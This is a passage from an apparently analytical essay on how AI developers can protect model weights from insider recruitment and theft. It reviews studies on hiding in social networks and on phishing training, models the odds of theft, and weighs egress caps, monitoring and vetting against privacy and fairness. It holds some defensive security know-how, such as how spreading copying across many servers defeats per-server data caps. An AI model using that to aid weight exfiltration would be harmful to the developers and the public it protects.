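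*A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) points out a weakness in these tests, which assumed that the person doing the ranking doesn't expect anyone to hide. *Strategic Evasion of Centrality Measures* (Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats hiding as a game in which the searcher chooses how to rank people, and the hider, who knows how the searcher chooses, then changes some ties.

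The searcher's best choice of centrality measure depended on the network. Where a few hubs had far more ties than anybody else, it was nearly always degree, because hubs still stand out after dropping a few ties. In artificial "small-world" networks, which combine tight groups with a few long-distance ties, it was nearly always eigenvector centrality. That was also the most frequent choice for the Facebook and Google+ fragments and for two of the three terrorist networks.

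An attacker who expected staff to hide could therefore switch to eigenvector centrality, which identified managers nearly as well as closeness did in the 2013 study.

Combining several kinds of tie also makes hiding harder. *Hiding in Multilayer Networks* (Waniek, Michalak and Rahwan, 2019) found that measures that used all of a network's layers together were more robust than those that treated each layer separately. An employee who unfriends a colleague on Facebook may still share a paper, a previous employer and a LinkedIn connection with them.

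The method seems hardly worth using for a developer's staff. It requires people to drop real friends, and an attacker with an older copy of the graph could see which ties were missing. Waniek and colleagues' version for groups is worse, because it requires members to befriend outsiders, possibly at random, which is how a socialbot gets into a network.

### Helping staff refuse

An employee who checks whether a message is genuine should use the contact details in the company directory, never those in the message. Checking takes time, so it makes sense to require it only for risky requests. If 3,000 employees each made two three-minute checks a week, the company would spend 300 hours a week on them, compared with six hours if only the 60 people with weight access made them.

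Checking a name doesn't help when the contact is a real person who is slowly winning an employee's trust. The Five Eyes guidance on fake recruiters covers some of the warning signs. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), a former FBI counterintelligence operative adds a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. By the time a security team notices, the employee may be too emotionally invested to listen, so the operative also recommends giving others a way to intervene.

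Most companies rely on training instead, and the evidence that it works is weak. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports the largest recent randomised trial, which covered more than 19,500 staff at UC San Diego Health over eight months of 2023. Everyone received simulated phishing emails about once a month. Staff in four training groups saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise if they clicked, while the control group saw only an error message.

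Training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. If the ten emails count equally, about 13.8 per cent of the control group clicked, against 12.0 per cent of the trained groups. An attacker who sent such an email to 20 people would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one click if they were untrained, and 92 per cent if they were trained.

Click rates depended far more on which email staff received than on the training. According to the trade publication HR Dive, 1.8 per cent of staff clicked on an email asking them to update their Outlook password, but 30.8 per cent clicked on one about a supposed change to the holiday policy.

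Ho and colleagues also found that training did so little because only people who clicked received any, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Staff who completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The separate annual security course, which every employee had to take, made no detectable difference.

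Other large studies are no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month trial with 14,000 corporate employees in which the trained group did worse than the control group. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and found training ineffective. Their earlier poster on the project, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, however, showed 37 per cent more reporting after interactive training than in the control group. Perhaps training increased reporting without reducing clicking, or perhaps the gain disappeared in the fuller analysis.

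Training may even do harm, though the evidence for this is less direct. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Everybody who clicked saw a training page, so this was not a controlled trial. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who had not.

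After adjusting for some people being more likely to click than others, the researchers estimated the effect of clicking and seeing the page at between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects differences between people, but that would not hold at the top of the range, where the effect would make up about two thirds of the raw gap. Training pages that urged people to report phishing, or that explained the emotions and mental shortcuts the email exploited, could largely remove the effect. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse.

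Reporting is a better goal than never clicking, because a single report can protect everyone. In Hydari and colleagues' data, only 5.6 per cent of the emails led to a report. At that rate, if people report independently, a message to 20 staff has a 69 per cent chance of producing at least one report. *A Serious Game for Simulating Cyberattacks to Teach Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that in the 14,000-employee trial, using staff reports to detect phishing worked well even though the training didn't. But if an attacker writes to only one employee, nobody else has the chance to report the message.

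Reporting a suspicious message has to be easy, and safe for staff who have already made a mistake. If a company punishes people for clicking a phishing link, they have a reason not to report it.

Ho's team recommend technical protection over more training. Their recommendations include two-factor login and password managers that check a page's address against the one they have stored. Such a password manager won't fill in the password on a fake page, even if the employee has been fooled.

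### Making a name worth less

Suppose an attacker has somehow obtained the full list of people with weight access. Secrecy and a confusing graph no longer help. What matters is how many people are on the list, how likely each approach is to work, and how likely the attacker is to get the weights out afterwards:

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − c × e)ⁿ

Here n is the number of people with access, c is the chance that an approach to one of them works, and e is the chance that one person's access then leads to a completed theft. The table assumes that c is one in 100 and that approaches are independent.

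| People with access | Access always leads to theft | Access leads to theft one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5% |

The figures are invented, but the formula applies to an attacker who already knows whom to approach, so it shows why these defences hold even if every name is public.

Reducing the number of people with access from 60 to ten gives attackers fewer people to target. It also slows down work when the right person is asleep or on holiday, and makes each of the ten a more attractive target than any of the original 60.

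Requiring a second employee's approval lowers e, as long as that employee independently checks the reason for the request. The requirement also causes delays, and as the number of requests grows, employees will be more tempted to approve them without reading them.

Limits on outgoing data work because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, and one server sends users 10,000 tokens a second. At about four bytes a token, the server sends 3.5 gigabytes a day. A cap of five gigabytes a day would not affect the service, but copying the weights out under that cap would take 400 days.

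The cap is less useful against a thief who controls many servers. If 1,000 servers each sent as much as the cap allows, the weights would be out in less than ten hours. A single cap on the whole group wouldn't help, because ordinary replies from 1,000 servers already add up to 3.5 terabytes a day. The developer would also need to check that the outgoing data is really text. Engineers sometimes have to move a model between data centres, so any limit needs exceptions, which a thief could try to use.

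Monitoring can catch a theft in progress. Companies typically use one system to gather security logs in one place, another to detect sensitive data leaving, and a third to flag unusual behaviour. How much privacy employees lose depends on how widely the company uses monitoring.

Suppose a monitoring system has a 90 per cent chance each year of flagging a thief and a 1 per cent chance of flagging an honest employee. If it watches 3,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, it will flag about 30 honest people, so about 97 per cent of those it flags will be innocent. If it watches only the 60 people with weight access, it should flag fewer than one honest person a year on average. It would miss a thief outside that group, but that person would still have to get into the systems it watches.

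### What developers did in 2026

Developers have hired many people to look for spies. According to Ma, figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks the workforce, show that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, and the chip maker Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs paid between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

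虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes the jobs in more detail. OpenAI wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. The investigator would piece together evidence from access records, interviews and open sources, so a company can also use OSINT to investigate its own staff. In early 2024, OpenAI had asked for only three years' experience for a similar but more junior role.

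According to Constantin, who relays a Financial Times report, OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" and keeps its public and private meeting rooms in separate areas. Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and says it vets personnel strictly.

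These reports describe security measures but don't show whether they work. Closed offices mainly protect know-how that could be overheard or seen on screens. They do less to protect weights, which an employee or hacker may be able to reach from elsewhere. The security reviews reported in December still found both OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerable to government hackers. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, adds that experts want stronger safeguards, more investment and more government oversight.

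Security teams also have limited power over executives. 虎嗅网 notes that they have no veto over executives' behaviour.

A company can't easily find out whether a new contact works for a foreign intelligence service, so it depends on governments to tell it. Military investigators say they are helping, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*). If that means companies hand over information and hear little back, they have less reason to report the next suspicious approach.

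### Dissent, trust and suspicion

Tools that help a company find spies can also help it find internal critics. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the three dispute this and fear the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Whoever is right, colleagues who saw the firings may hesitate to raise concerns.

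That would be bad for security as well as for safety. Developers depend on employees to report strange messages, and people are less likely to confide in a team they think is investigating them. A developer can reduce the conflict by assigning reports of suspicious approaches and investigations of press leaks to different people. It can also publish rules on what it monitors and give staff a protected way to raise safety concerns with outsiders.

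Vetting can intrude deeply on private life. The security officers quoted by 虎嗅网 recommend checking a candidate's background, social contacts and finances, and even using lie detector tests. These tests are poor at telling liars from nervous people, and a financial check may reveal a divorce or a relative's illness that has nothing to do with spying. Such checks are easier to justify for someone who will handle the weights than for a recruiter or a lawyer.

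Security measures may burden foreign staff more than others. Within days of the news that OpenAI had found a recording device, a conservative American blog ran Sexton (2026), *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* The headline uses one criminal case to cast suspicion on everyone born abroad. A security team can make the same mistake less openly. Requiring clearances could make this worse because the United States normally grants them only to citizens, which would leave few foreign members on the team to object.

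Rules based on access are fairer than rules based on nationality and probably work better. If everyone who can reach the weights goes through the same checks, a developer doesn't have to guess which nationalities are risky, and it won't overlook a citizen who needs money.

### Auditing one's own exposure

A developer knows who has access to its model weights, so unlike outsiders, it can check whether a stranger could identify those people from public information.

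The developer would first ask for volunteers among the people with access to the weights, and make sure that refusing has no consequences. A small team would then look only at what a stranger can see, without using fake accounts or sending friend requests. The team would record a few facts about each volunteer, such as whether a public profile names the systems they work on. It would tell each volunteer their own result in private and help them make any changes they want.

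Rebuilding the whole staff graph is harder to justify, because friend lists include people who have not agreed to take part. The team could restrict the graph to ties between volunteers, but the missing ties would make any ranking less reliable. Studying job descriptions avoids this problem and probably tests the greater danger.

Chance can also mislead the auditors. Suppose an analyst who doesn't know who has access uses public clues to pick 20 of the 3,000 staff, looking only at staff who have consented, and two of the 20 are among the 60 with access. That is a lift of 5, but a random pick would do at least as well about 6 per cent of the time. Finding three would be much stronger evidence, since a random pick would find three or more less than 1 per cent of the time.

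The results would be useful to a thief, because a file that ranks people with access to the weights by how easy they are to find is close to a list of targets. The team should delete the individual records once the volunteers have seen them and keep only totals, such as "12 of 40 profiles named a sensitive system". Managers should never see individual results or use them in appraisals.
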